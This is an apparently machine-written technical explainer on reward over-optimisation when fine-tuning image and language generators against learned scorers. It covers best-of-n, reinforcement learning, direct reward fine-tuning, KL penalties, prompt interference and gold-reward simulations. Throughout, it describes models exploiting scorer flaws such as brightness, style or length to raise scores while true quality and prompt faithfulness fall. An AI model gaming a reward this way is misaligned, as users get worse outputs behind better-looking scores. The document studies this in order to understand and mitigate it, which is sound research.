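# Over-optimising a learned reward when fine-tuning a generative predictor: better averages, worse hard cases

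## How a predictor is fine-tuned on a learned reward

A generative predictor is a model that takes an input and samples an output from a learned distribution, so the same input can give many different outputs. Examples include models that generate images from text, and others that generate text, human motion, or the poses a drug molecule might take in a protein. Developers first train the predictor on data, which produces the base model. Imitating data is only a rough match for what people want, so developers often train a second model to score outputs, then adjust the predictor until its outputs score higher. The scoring model is called a learned reward, reward model or proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is the quality people care about but cannot compute directly.

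The learned reward is an imperfect estimate of the true reward. Past some point, more training can keep raising the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. A separate worry is that average quality can improve while outputs stay bad or get worse on hard cases, the inputs on which the base model usually does badly.

Take a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, together with PickScore, a scorer that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues introduced in *Pick-a-Pic* (2023).

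### From choices to scores

Kirstain and colleagues built a web app in which a user types a prompt, gets two images, and either picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one and the user chooses again. They trained PickScore on 583,747 of these choices, covering 37,523 prompts.

A choice between two images is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every image x has some hidden score r(x, c) for the prompt c, and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of a person choosing one image over the other:

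P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, c) − r(B, c)))

Suppose the scorer gives image A 2.0 and image B 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a user picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the scorer gave to the user's actual choice. If the user picked A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the user picked B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the gap the other way almost three times as hard. After hundreds of thousands of these updates, the scores roughly reproduce the choices. PickScore uses an equivalent formula and counts a tie as half a choice for each image.

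Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) states more generally that adding a constant to every score changes nothing. For image scorers, both images in a training pair share a prompt, so the constant can even differ from one prompt to the next without changing the training loss. A low raw score on some prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is hard, because the zero point for that prompt may just be low.

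The resulting scorer, PickScore, predicted held-out choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing, which scores above 50% because ties earn half-marks. The annotators were friends and colleagues of the research team who had not written the prompts and could not know what the users had in mind, so the comparison shows only that PickScore predicts users' choices better than outsiders do.

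Those errors are not spread evenly. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) held an image fixed and checked whether a scorer rated a correct prompt above an incorrect one. PickScore did so 51.7% and 50.6% of the time on two tests of spatial relations, where chance is 50%, and 52.8% on one counting test, though 73.8% on another. They argue that two images for the same prompt usually differ in style, flaws and content all at once, so a scorer can predict most choices from looks alone. The test is arguably a bit harsh, because it compares scores across prompts, and training on same-prompt pairs doesn't determine how those scores compare. But Kirstain and colleagues had already noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than the model they built it from, and that its choices were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

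More data and a bigger scorer help only partly. HPSv3, a later scorer trained on more than a million pairs, beats PickScore on most of Su and colleagues' tests. But on a test of who is doing what to whom in a picture, it scores 66.9%, while the general vision-language model it was fine-tuned from scores 83.4%. Fine-tuning on human preferences weakened its ability to check a picture against a description.

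### The objective is an average

With a scorer in hand, the developer needs something to maximise. The standard choice is the mean learned reward:

J = average of r(x, c), over prompts c from the training set and images x that the model samples for c

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, write the same J as an average over prompts and starting noises. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt, the starting noise and the model's weights fully determine the image, so for given weights the randomness comes only from the prompt and the starting noise.

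### Three ways to raise the score

The simplest method, best-of-n, leaves the model unchanged. The developer samples n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues did this with PickScore, varying both the starting noise and some stock phrases added to the prompt, and human raters preferred the selected image to the model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Best-of-n takes n times the computation for every image served, and it can only return images that the base model produces within n tries.

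Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights using only the reward's value. The developer samples a batch of images, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, sampled 24 images per prompt at each step and compared each image with the average for its own prompt, which also cancels the reward's arbitrary zero point. Because only the value matters, the reward can be anything that returns a number, including a rule-based object detector or a file size. The drawback is that the feedback is noisy, because each image gets only one number for a long chain of denoising steps, and it takes many samples to work out which changes helped.

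Direct reward fine-tuning uses the slope of the score as well as the score itself. PickScore is a neural network, so the developer can calculate how much its score would change if any given pixel got slightly brighter. Back-propagation carries these slopes through the denoising steps to the predictor's weights, which the developer then adjusts in the direction that raises the score. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, and the earlier ReFL both work this way. The approach needs a differentiable reward, and *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) classifies current methods by whether they have this requirement. It can also be much faster than reinforcement learning. Clark and colleagues used it to raise an aesthetics model's scores more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement learning method did.

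*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) argues that the extra information direct fine-tuning gets from the scorer's slope can make over-optimisation worse. On the same random sampling chain, direct fine-tuning and reinforcement learning estimate the same gradient on average. But direct fine-tuning follows the scorer's slope exactly in every sample, including directions that raise the score without improving the picture, while reinforcement learning takes small, clipped steps along a version blurred by sampling noise. In the paper's comparison using one reward, reinforcement learning ended with an FID of 18.84 and back-propagation with 21.72, where FID measures the distance between generated and real images and lower is better. This result is suggestive at most, because the back-propagation runs also used noise-free sampling and cut the backward pass short, and the reward measured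 similarity to another model's image, not human preference. The reinforcement learning runs over-optimised too, as their reward kept rising after quality had levelled off.

The choice between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling matters more for some prompts than for others. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning with best-of-16 from its base model. Over all 398 prompts, best-of-16 scored 9.3 points lower than a single image from the trained model, but the two were about level on the four fifths of prompts that did not ask for a position. On the rest ("one object left of another"), a person looking through eight base images found a correct one for only 52% of prompts, whereas a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. The reward in that training came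 from an object detector that checks positions, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same gain with a scorer that is near chance on spatial relations.

### Staying near the base model

J has no term that keeps the outputs sensible. It is highest for a model that always produces the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, usually measured by the KL divergence. For a given prompt, this is the average, over images from the fine-tuned model, of the logarithm of each image's probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the base model. It is zero if the two models behave identically. Suppose the base model produces a watercolour for a prompt 10% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 90% of the time, with nothing else changed. Each watercolour is then nine times likelier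 and every other image nine times rarer, so the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76.

The penalised objective is J − β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives its exact solution, in which the new probability of an image is proportional to the old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the image's score. With β = 1, if one image scores 2 points more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7. Halving β raises that factor to about 55. A real network only approximates this solution. Under the formula, an image that the base model would almost never make stays unlikely unless its score is high enough to offset the penalty, whether or not that score is correct. The KL term is also an average over prompts, so it can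 be small even if the model's output shifts a lot on a few of them.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts which changes to the weights are possible. The developer freezes the base weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains a pair of thin matrices, called an adapter, whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 adapter has about half a million trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This saves memory and lets the developer strengthen or weaken the fine-tuning afterwards by rescaling the adapter. However, LoRA does not measure how far the outputs have moved, and even a small adapter can change them a lot.

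### Over-optimisation, and two different tails

Ban and colleagues saw over-optimisation in a current 32-billion-parameter image model, FLUX.2-dev, while using both LoRA and a small KL penalty. They trained it by reinforcement learning against a single preference score, using PickScore in one run and, in another, a Bradley–Terry scorer that they had fitted to about 5 million human votes. The score kept rising, but an independent AI judge's ratings of quality soon levelled off and then declined. Faithfulness to the prompt declined most, dropping below the base model's level and continuing to fall.

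Uehara and colleagues attribute this sort of failure to the limited range of images the scorer was trained on. Optimisation moves the model toward images outside that range, where a high score may mean very little. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists brightness, contrast, saturation and general style among the features that a tuned image model can exploit.

People use "the tail" to mean different things when discussing hard cases and over-optimisation. The tail of the inputs consists of hard cases, such as a prompt for four blue cups to the left of a kettle, which the base model nearly always gets wrong. The high-reward tail consists of the images that the scorer rates highest, and every prompt has one, including "a cat". Over-optimisation in the high-reward tail can spoil pictures of cats, which the base model drew well. The model can also keep failing on a hard prompt without any extreme scores,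 because the scorer cannot tell four cups from five. Both problems can occur in one prompt, but evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other.

### What the average leaves out

J depends only on the total of gains and losses across prompts. Suppose fine-tuning raises the learned reward by 0.3 on nine prompts and lowers it by 1.5 on a tenth. The average rises by 0.12, as it would if every prompt improved by 0.12, and the objective gives no reason to favour either outcome. Rare types of prompt have even less effect. If a type makes up 1% of the training set and its score drops by 5 points, a gain of 0.06 on everything else more than offsets the loss. Prompts outside the training set have no weight. Ban and colleagues filtered their training set down to 10,000 prompts, removing, among others, very short prompts and those that depend on obscure names.

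Gains also offset losses within a single score. Ban and colleagues attribute the loss of faithfulness to using one number for both beauty and accuracy, so an image can lose a requested object and still score higher if it becomes more beautiful.

Even in the best results, a good average hid many clear losses. With extra rewards for following the prompt, one version of FLUX.2-dev reached a win rate of 64.2% against the base model on 1,000 validation prompts, but clearly lost on 204 of them. A second version, with added safeguards against known exploits, had almost the same win rate, 63.5%, and 234 clear losses. Both versions clearly lost on only 92 of the same prompts, so their losses were largely on different inputs. A loss means only that the judge chose the base model's image, and many of the losing images may have been good. The counts therefore show that results varied across prompts,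 but not that the hard prompts fared worst.

Finding out which cases get worse takes several kinds of evidence, much of it from training methods other than direct reward fine-tuning. Simulations in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward mostly use language models, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning. So do most trials of reward ensembles, which combine several learned rewards. Experiments that back-propagate a reward through the generator come mainly from image models, and they usually report averages and sample pictures. Regularisation toward the base model has been tested with both reinforcement learning and direct fine-tuning. Comparing a model's results case by case before and after training works for any method. Under any method, though, retesting only the cases that the base model failed is misleading, because some of them will look better the second time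 by luck alone.

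## Theory: why the average can rise while hard cases fall

Suppose a validation set has 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and true quality runs from 0 to 1. The easy cases start at 0.80 and the hard ones at 0.30. Fine-tuning adds 0.05 to every easy case and subtracts 0.20 from every hard one. The easy cases gain 45 points in total and the hard cases lose 20, so the mean rises from 0.75 to 0.775 even though the hard cases lose two thirds of their quality. If the hard cases had dropped to zero, the mean would still have risen to 0.765.

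These numbers are an illustration, not results from a real model, and they leave open why training would produce such a pattern.

### One training step

Write L(x) for the average learned reward of the outputs that the predictor samples for input x, and R(x) for their average true reward. Training raises J, the average of L(x) over the training inputs. Each of these quantities has a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the model, and which points in the direction that raises the quantity fastest. Let g be the gradient of J, that is, the average of the gradients of L(x) over all the training inputs. One training step moves the weights by η × g, where η is the step size. If the step is small, then

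change in R(x) ≈ η × ⟨∇R(x), g⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other. So the true quality on an input falls when the direction that would improve it opposes the average direction that training follows.

If x is one of N training inputs, its own contribution to g can be separated from everyone else's:

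change in R(x) ≈ (η/N) × ⟨∇R(x), ∇L(x)⟩ + (η/N) × the sum of ⟨∇R(x), ∇L(x′)⟩ over all other inputs x′

Either part can be negative. The input's own part is negative if the learned reward is wrong about x, so that raising the score makes the outputs for x worse. The other part is negative if improving the outputs for other inputs makes those for x worse, which is possible because all inputs share the same weights. Researchers call this interference.

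Even with a perfect learned reward, a model with only two weights can improve on average while getting worse on hard inputs. Suppose 90% of the inputs are easy and improve fastest in the direction (1, 0), while the other 10% are hard and improve fastest in the direction (−0.5, 1). The average gradient is then 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.85, 0.1). Its inner product is 0.85 with the easy direction and −0.325 with the hard direction, so a small step along the average gradient improves the easy inputs and the mean but makes the hard inputs worse.

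Reward error alone can also make the hard inputs worse, without any interference. Suppose the hard inputs improve in the direction (0, 1), which has no effect on the easy ones, but the scorer reverses the sign and gives them a gradient of (0, −1). The average gradient is then (0.9, −0.1). Its inner product with the true direction of improvement is 0.9 for easy inputs and −0.1 for hard ones, so the hard inputs get worse.

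With a perfect reward, the mean change over all inputs is η times the squared length of g, which can't be negative. A small enough step therefore won't lower the average, but it can still make the output for a particular input worse. Rare inputs are more at risk because they contribute little to g, so the other inputs mostly determine its direction, and because the scorer has probably seen few examples like them.

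The expansion applies to any method that follows the gradient of J, including direct reward fine-tuning. It doesn't apply to best-of-n, which keeps the weights fixed, so a hard case can get worse only through errors in the learned reward.

### Interference with a correct reward

The best measurements of interference come from language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. A program checks each answer against the known solution, which leaves little room for error in the reward.

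Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, used the same first-order expansion and estimated the inner product between each problem's gradient and the average gradient. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they compared 86 hard problems, solved less than 10% of the time, with 464 easy ones, solved more than 85% of the time. The inner products clustered below zero for the hard problems and above zero for the easy ones, while the mean was positive. A second model, with 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones, showed the same pattern. A small step that raises the average success rate would therefore tend to lower success on the hard problems.

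The effect may not be this clear in general. To save computation, the team used only the weights in the final hidden layer. They also left out problems of medium difficulty, so the average gradient came mostly from easy problems.

Favouring hard problems can also lower the average. The same team trained a smaller model to get at least one of eight attempts right. This objective multiplies each problem's gradient by 8 × (1 − p)^7, where p is the current success rate, so a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gets a weight of about 5.6, and one that it solves 90% of the time gets less than a millionth. Over five runs, the chance of success within eight attempts rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but the chance of success on a single attempt fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

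Ordinary training, which maximises single-attempt success, can have the opposite effect. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. On the Minerva benchmark, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. The base model therefore occasionally solved some problems that the trained model almost never did. On the 2024 problems from a US maths competition, however, the same model improved on both measures.

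Nguyen and colleagues blame interference and the tendency of already-solved problems to supply most of the training signal. They then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and switched to a KL penalty that discourages forgetting the base model's answers. The 256-attempt figure on Minerva rose to 71.7%, and single-attempt accuracy was slightly higher, at 30.4%. This fits their explanation, but they changed two things at once, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from reducing interference.

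An image model also shares its weights across prompts, so we should expect some interference, but we can't infer how much from these results.

### Random noise in the reward

Reward error can take many forms, and the simplest is random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a learned reward that equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, where both follow a normal distribution. Among outputs with a learned reward of s, the average true reward is

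E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the shrinkage factor, the share of an unusually high score that reflects real quality. Suppose both means are 0, the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The factor is then 1 / 1.5, or two thirds. Outputs that score 3 have an average true reward of 2, and outputs that score 6 have an average of 4.

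The results are increasingly disappointing because the shortfall grows from 1 to 2, but the true reward still doubles. The factor is positive whenever the true reward varies, so a higher score always goes with a higher expected true reward.

Under this model, hard cases can improve less than easy ones. Suppose nearly all of the base model's outputs for some prompt are bad, so the true reward has a variance of only 0.1 while the noise still has a variance of 0.5. The shrinkage factor is then one sixth, and raising the score by 3 raises the true reward by only 0.5. That could widen the gap between easy and hard cases, but it couldn't produce the losses in the opening example.

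In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the true reward rose and then fell, which this kind of noise cannot fully explain. One possibility is that huge errors were more common than under a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that Uehara and colleagues give for image models, in which the outputs leave the range of the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the scorer learns to reward length and continues to do so well past the point where extra words help.

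The noise model has a further problem when applied to direct reward fine-tuning. It describes picking outputs by score, as in best-of-n, where only the size of the errors matters. A method that follows slopes also depends on how quickly the errors change from one image to the next. If the true reward is a smooth wave, the error might be a ripple on top of it with a tenth of the height and twenty times the frequency. The ripple hardly affects which outputs score highest, but its slopes are twice as steep as the wave's, so an optimiser that follows the combined slope will often follow the ripple.

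Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, suggest that a reward's scores are least trustworthy where the reward is sharpest. They define sharpness as how far the score drops under the worst small change to an image's pixels. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT against the preference scorer HPSv2, and during training they also scored the images with PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is suggestive, but many things change together over the course of training, so these correlations are weak evidence that sharpness makes the images worse.

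### When every output scores about the same

Some hard inputs barely respond to training at all. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a result about when this happens. In policy-gradient training, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, each sampled output pushes the weights in proportion to the gap between its reward and the average reward for that input. If all the outputs score about the same, every gap is close to zero, and so is the total push. The theorem puts a limit on its size:

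length of ∇L(x) ≤ 6 × T × γ × σ^(2/3)

Here T is the number of tokens in the output, γ measures how strongly the weights affect the model's raw token scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across outputs for that input. If σ shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the limit shrinks by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so an input whose outputs are all equally terrible changes the model as little as one whose outputs are all equally excellent.

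Razin and colleagues found this problem in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, where a considerable number of inputs had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. On two of these datasets, the correlation between an input's initial spread and how much its reward changed was 0.48 and 0.46 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 and 0.16 when the researchers trained on example answers instead.

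Reinforcement learning failed to learn low-spread inputs in a reasonable time even in small classification tasks where the gradient was computed exactly over every possible answer, so a failure to sample good answers can't be the explanation. Training on the correct labels learned the same inputs quickly. The Adam optimiser, which rescales updates when gradients are small, didn't help because it rescales the gradient for the whole batch, and the low-spread inputs still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest.

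In the first-order formula, a vanishing gradient removes a hard input's own contribution and leaves the contributions of all the others. Updates from the easy inputs then determine how the model's output on the hard input changes. The vanishing gradient doesn't make the hard case worse by itself, but it leaves the hard input with no contribution to counter any harm from those updates.

#### Does this carry over to direct reward fine-tuning?

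The proof doesn't apply directly to diffusion models. It relies on the softmax function, which language models use to turn raw scores into probabilities for a finite list of tokens. Diffusion models produce continuous images, and for continuous outputs a small spread in reward doesn't necessarily mean a small gradient.

Suppose a model outputs a single number, θ + σw, where θ is its only weight and w is random noise with standard deviation 1. The reward is 5 times the output. As σ shrinks, the outputs become nearly identical, and so do their rewards. But raising θ by 1 still raises the reward by 5, and direct fine-tuning computes this slope exactly from each sample. The policy gradient also averages 5, because a small shift in θ greatly changes the outputs' probabilities when they are tightly bunched.

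A flat reward does stop direct fine-tuning. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compared the two kinds of gradient estimate for simulated physical systems, such as a ball that might hit or miss a target. For smooth rewards, the two agree on average. For a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, the slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the slope-based estimate is zero for every sample. A follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), describes the same trade-off, in which slope-based estimates are usually less noisy but can be systematically wrong when the reward has jumps.

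For example, suppose the reward is 1 if the output is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the outputs have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of them succeed. The true gradient of the success rate with respect to the mean is 0.054, but direct fine-tuning would compute a gradient of exactly 0. Reinforcement learning would estimate this gradient correctly on average, but with 24 samples per step, about 58% of steps would have no successes.

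Smoothing out the jump helps less than one might hope, because if the reward climbs from 0 to 1 over a very narrow range, nearly every sample still has a slope of zero and a rare few have enormous slopes. Suh and colleagues point out that the estimates then nearly always agree with each other, so they look reliable even though they are badly wrong.

Preference scorers such as PickScore are neural networks without sharp jumps, so their slopes are rarely zero in every direction. But a scorer whose accuracy on spatial relations is near chance presumably has little useful slope for moving an object from right to left, though it may have plenty for changing contrast or lighting. If the base model always gets a prompt wrong in the same way, direct fine-tuning would then keep changing the images without fixing the mistake. Reinforcement learning can also make such changes, but only in ways that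 its samples already differ. These are predictions from the formulas, not experimental findings.

### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from reward errors in the high-reward region, where the scorer has to distinguish excellent outputs from good ones.

Their theorem concerns the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective. They measure true reward by rank, so that for every input the base model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). They assume that the learned reward is spread just as evenly but may put the outputs in the wrong order. The KL divergence then depends only on β, however wrong the order is. The average true reward is a weighted average over all outputs, with each output weighted in proportion to e^(u/β), where u is its learned score.

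With β = 0.05, these weights raise the top tenth of outputs by learned score from 10% of what the model produces to 86%. The table below gives the average true reward that the formula predicts for four scorers. Optimisation gets stronger down the table, and the base model's average is 0.50.

| β | Correct order | Worst tenth in reverse order | Best tenth in reverse order | Worst 1% scored highest |
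|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

Shuffling the worst tenth makes no visible difference, because the fine-tuned model almost never produces those outputs. Shuffling the best tenth makes the true reward rise and then fall slightly, a pattern that independent normal noise can never produce. The damage is limited because the model still produces outputs from the best tenth.

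The last column shows a much worse case, which Zhang and colleagues do not plot. Here the scorer ranks the very worst outputs above everything else. The model looks fine after mild optimisation, but strong optimisation leaves it worse than when it started. The scorer therefore needs to be accurate on the outputs it rates highly, whether or not they are any good. Even a scorer that is excellent at ranking good outputs can still fail if it places a few terrible ones at the top.

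Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models. They used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second model checks one by one, and refined them by asking a model what distinguished one answer from another. On medical questions, rubrics refined with a pair of answers from a weaker model led to a win rate of 22.4% against a strong reference model, while rubrics refined with a pair from a stronger model led to 26.5%. The rubrics refined with the stronger model's answers were more accurate on high-quality answers (45.8% versus 42.2%) but less accurate on low-quality ones (66.7% versus 67.9%), as one would expect if accuracy on high-quality answers matters most.

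In the same experiments, higher accuracy on good answers did not always come with a higher win rate. The rubrics with the highest accuracy, 49.2%, gave a win rate of 31.4%, while another set with 47.9% accuracy gave 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates may partly reflect its biases.

We can learn little about hard prompts from the theorem, because it measures an image's quality by its rank among images for the same prompt. The best tenth of images for "a cat" may be superb, while the best tenth for "four cups to the left of a kettle" may all show the wrong number of cups. A fine-tuned model could score 0.95 by this measure on both prompts and still fail the second one every time.

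### Harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward errors do no harm and that a few help. They analyse how policy-gradient training proceeds over time. In the simplest version, the push towards an output equals its current probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward.

Some reward errors are harmless because the output still scores below average. If a bad output should score −1 but gets −0.5, and the average is 0, training will usually push its probability down either way. Other errors are harmless because the base model almost never produces the output, so a wrong score has almost no effect on training, at least for a while. For the proof to cover longer training, the initial probability must be exponentially smaller, so this protection wears off.

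The helpful errors are those that give mediocre outputs too low a reward. Suppose that the best output has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The push towards the best output is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as strong. The model therefore first learns to produce the mediocre output nearly all the time. By then the average is close to 0.8, the gaps between it and the two outputs' rewards are small, and progress almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre output a low reward, the model skips this stage and learns the best output sooner.

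By the same reasoning, a wrong score can do harm even when it isn't the highest. If the scorer gives a middling reward to a bad but common output, the model can get stuck on it. The more familiar danger is that a bad output scores above the best one, and the model can then end up producing only the bad output.

Stalling is most likely on hard inputs, where good outputs are rare and passable ones are common. This is another reason a hard case might keep failing even with a perfectly accurate reward. In one experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could lead it to learn both. In other cases, giving half the reward for each worked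 and the stricter reward failed.

In Shang and colleagues' analysis, errors on rare outputs are harmless, while in *Chasing the Tail*, a few terrible outputs at the top of the ranking can ruin the model. These results are compatible because they describe different stages of training. *Chasing the Tail* describes the final solution, in which a high enough score makes up for any low starting probability. Shang and colleagues describe the path to that solution, which may take so long that training ends first. Stopping early can therefore protect a model from errors that would eventually dominate.

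Direct reward fine-tuning may get less of this protection. A policy gradient can only reinforce outputs that the model already samples, but the scorer's gradient points from an ordinary image towards a higher-scoring neighbour, even one the base model would never have produced. Errors on rare images could then matter much earlier, though neither analysis covers this case.

### What theory cannot settle for a real predictor

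To use the first-order formula to predict which inputs a training step will damage, a developer would need the gradient of the true reward, which nobody can compute. Substituting a second scorer for the true reward would help only if its mistakes were different from the first one's. The formula also covers only one small step. Nguyen and colleagues found that each training batch's influence on other problems grew as training went on, so an inner product computed at the start may not reliably predict what happens thousands of steps later.

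The theorems about training over time rest on strong assumptions. Shang and colleagues analyse a single input, a model without hidden layers, and exact gradients. With one input there can be no interference between inputs, so their result cannot show easy cases improving at the expense of hard ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that training reaches the ideal solution for each input separately, which also rules out interference. Neither paper models backpropagating a scorer's gradient through the denoising steps of a diffusion model.

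Shang and colleagues ran one useful test of how well this kind of theory predicts real results. They used their classification to design a better accuracy measure for reward models, one that ignores mistakes that are harmless according to the theory. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The test covered average gains, which should be easier to predict than results on particular hard inputs.

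## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Tracking the true reward through a training run would take a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which labels pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against one of the proxies. Because the gold model can score any output without human labour, they could see when the true reward stopped rising.

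### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the team made 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They shifted the scores so the base model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

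The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tested ensembles in the same set-up, explains that this difference in size imitates how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. The design is now common. For example, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to relabel 30,000 pairs.

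To describe how the gold score rose and then fell, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. Roughly, α sets how fast it rises at first and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples, n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

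With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen for illustration, the best-of-n curve has slope 1 − 0.4d and peaks at d = 2.5, where the gain is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Best-of-16 already gains 0.99, and best-of-60,000 still gains 1.16, so on this curve most of the benefit comes early and overshooting the peak loses fairly little. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so its position is very sensitive to β.

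Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found no formula that fitted the proxy scores equally well.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. A model can also move a long way from the base model in directions that affect neither score, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation under different methods. Plots of the gold score against the proxy score looked much more alike for the two methods, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

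Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the team could keep α fixed and vary only β.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

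The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The team tried only these two sizes.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

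√min(log M, K)

The model is a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. The proof puts two separate limits on the gain.

The KL budget sets one limit on how much reward a model can gain. The base model in this set-up chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. By a standard inequality, a model within a KL divergence of K from the base model can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Minimising this over t gives a limit of σ√(2K).

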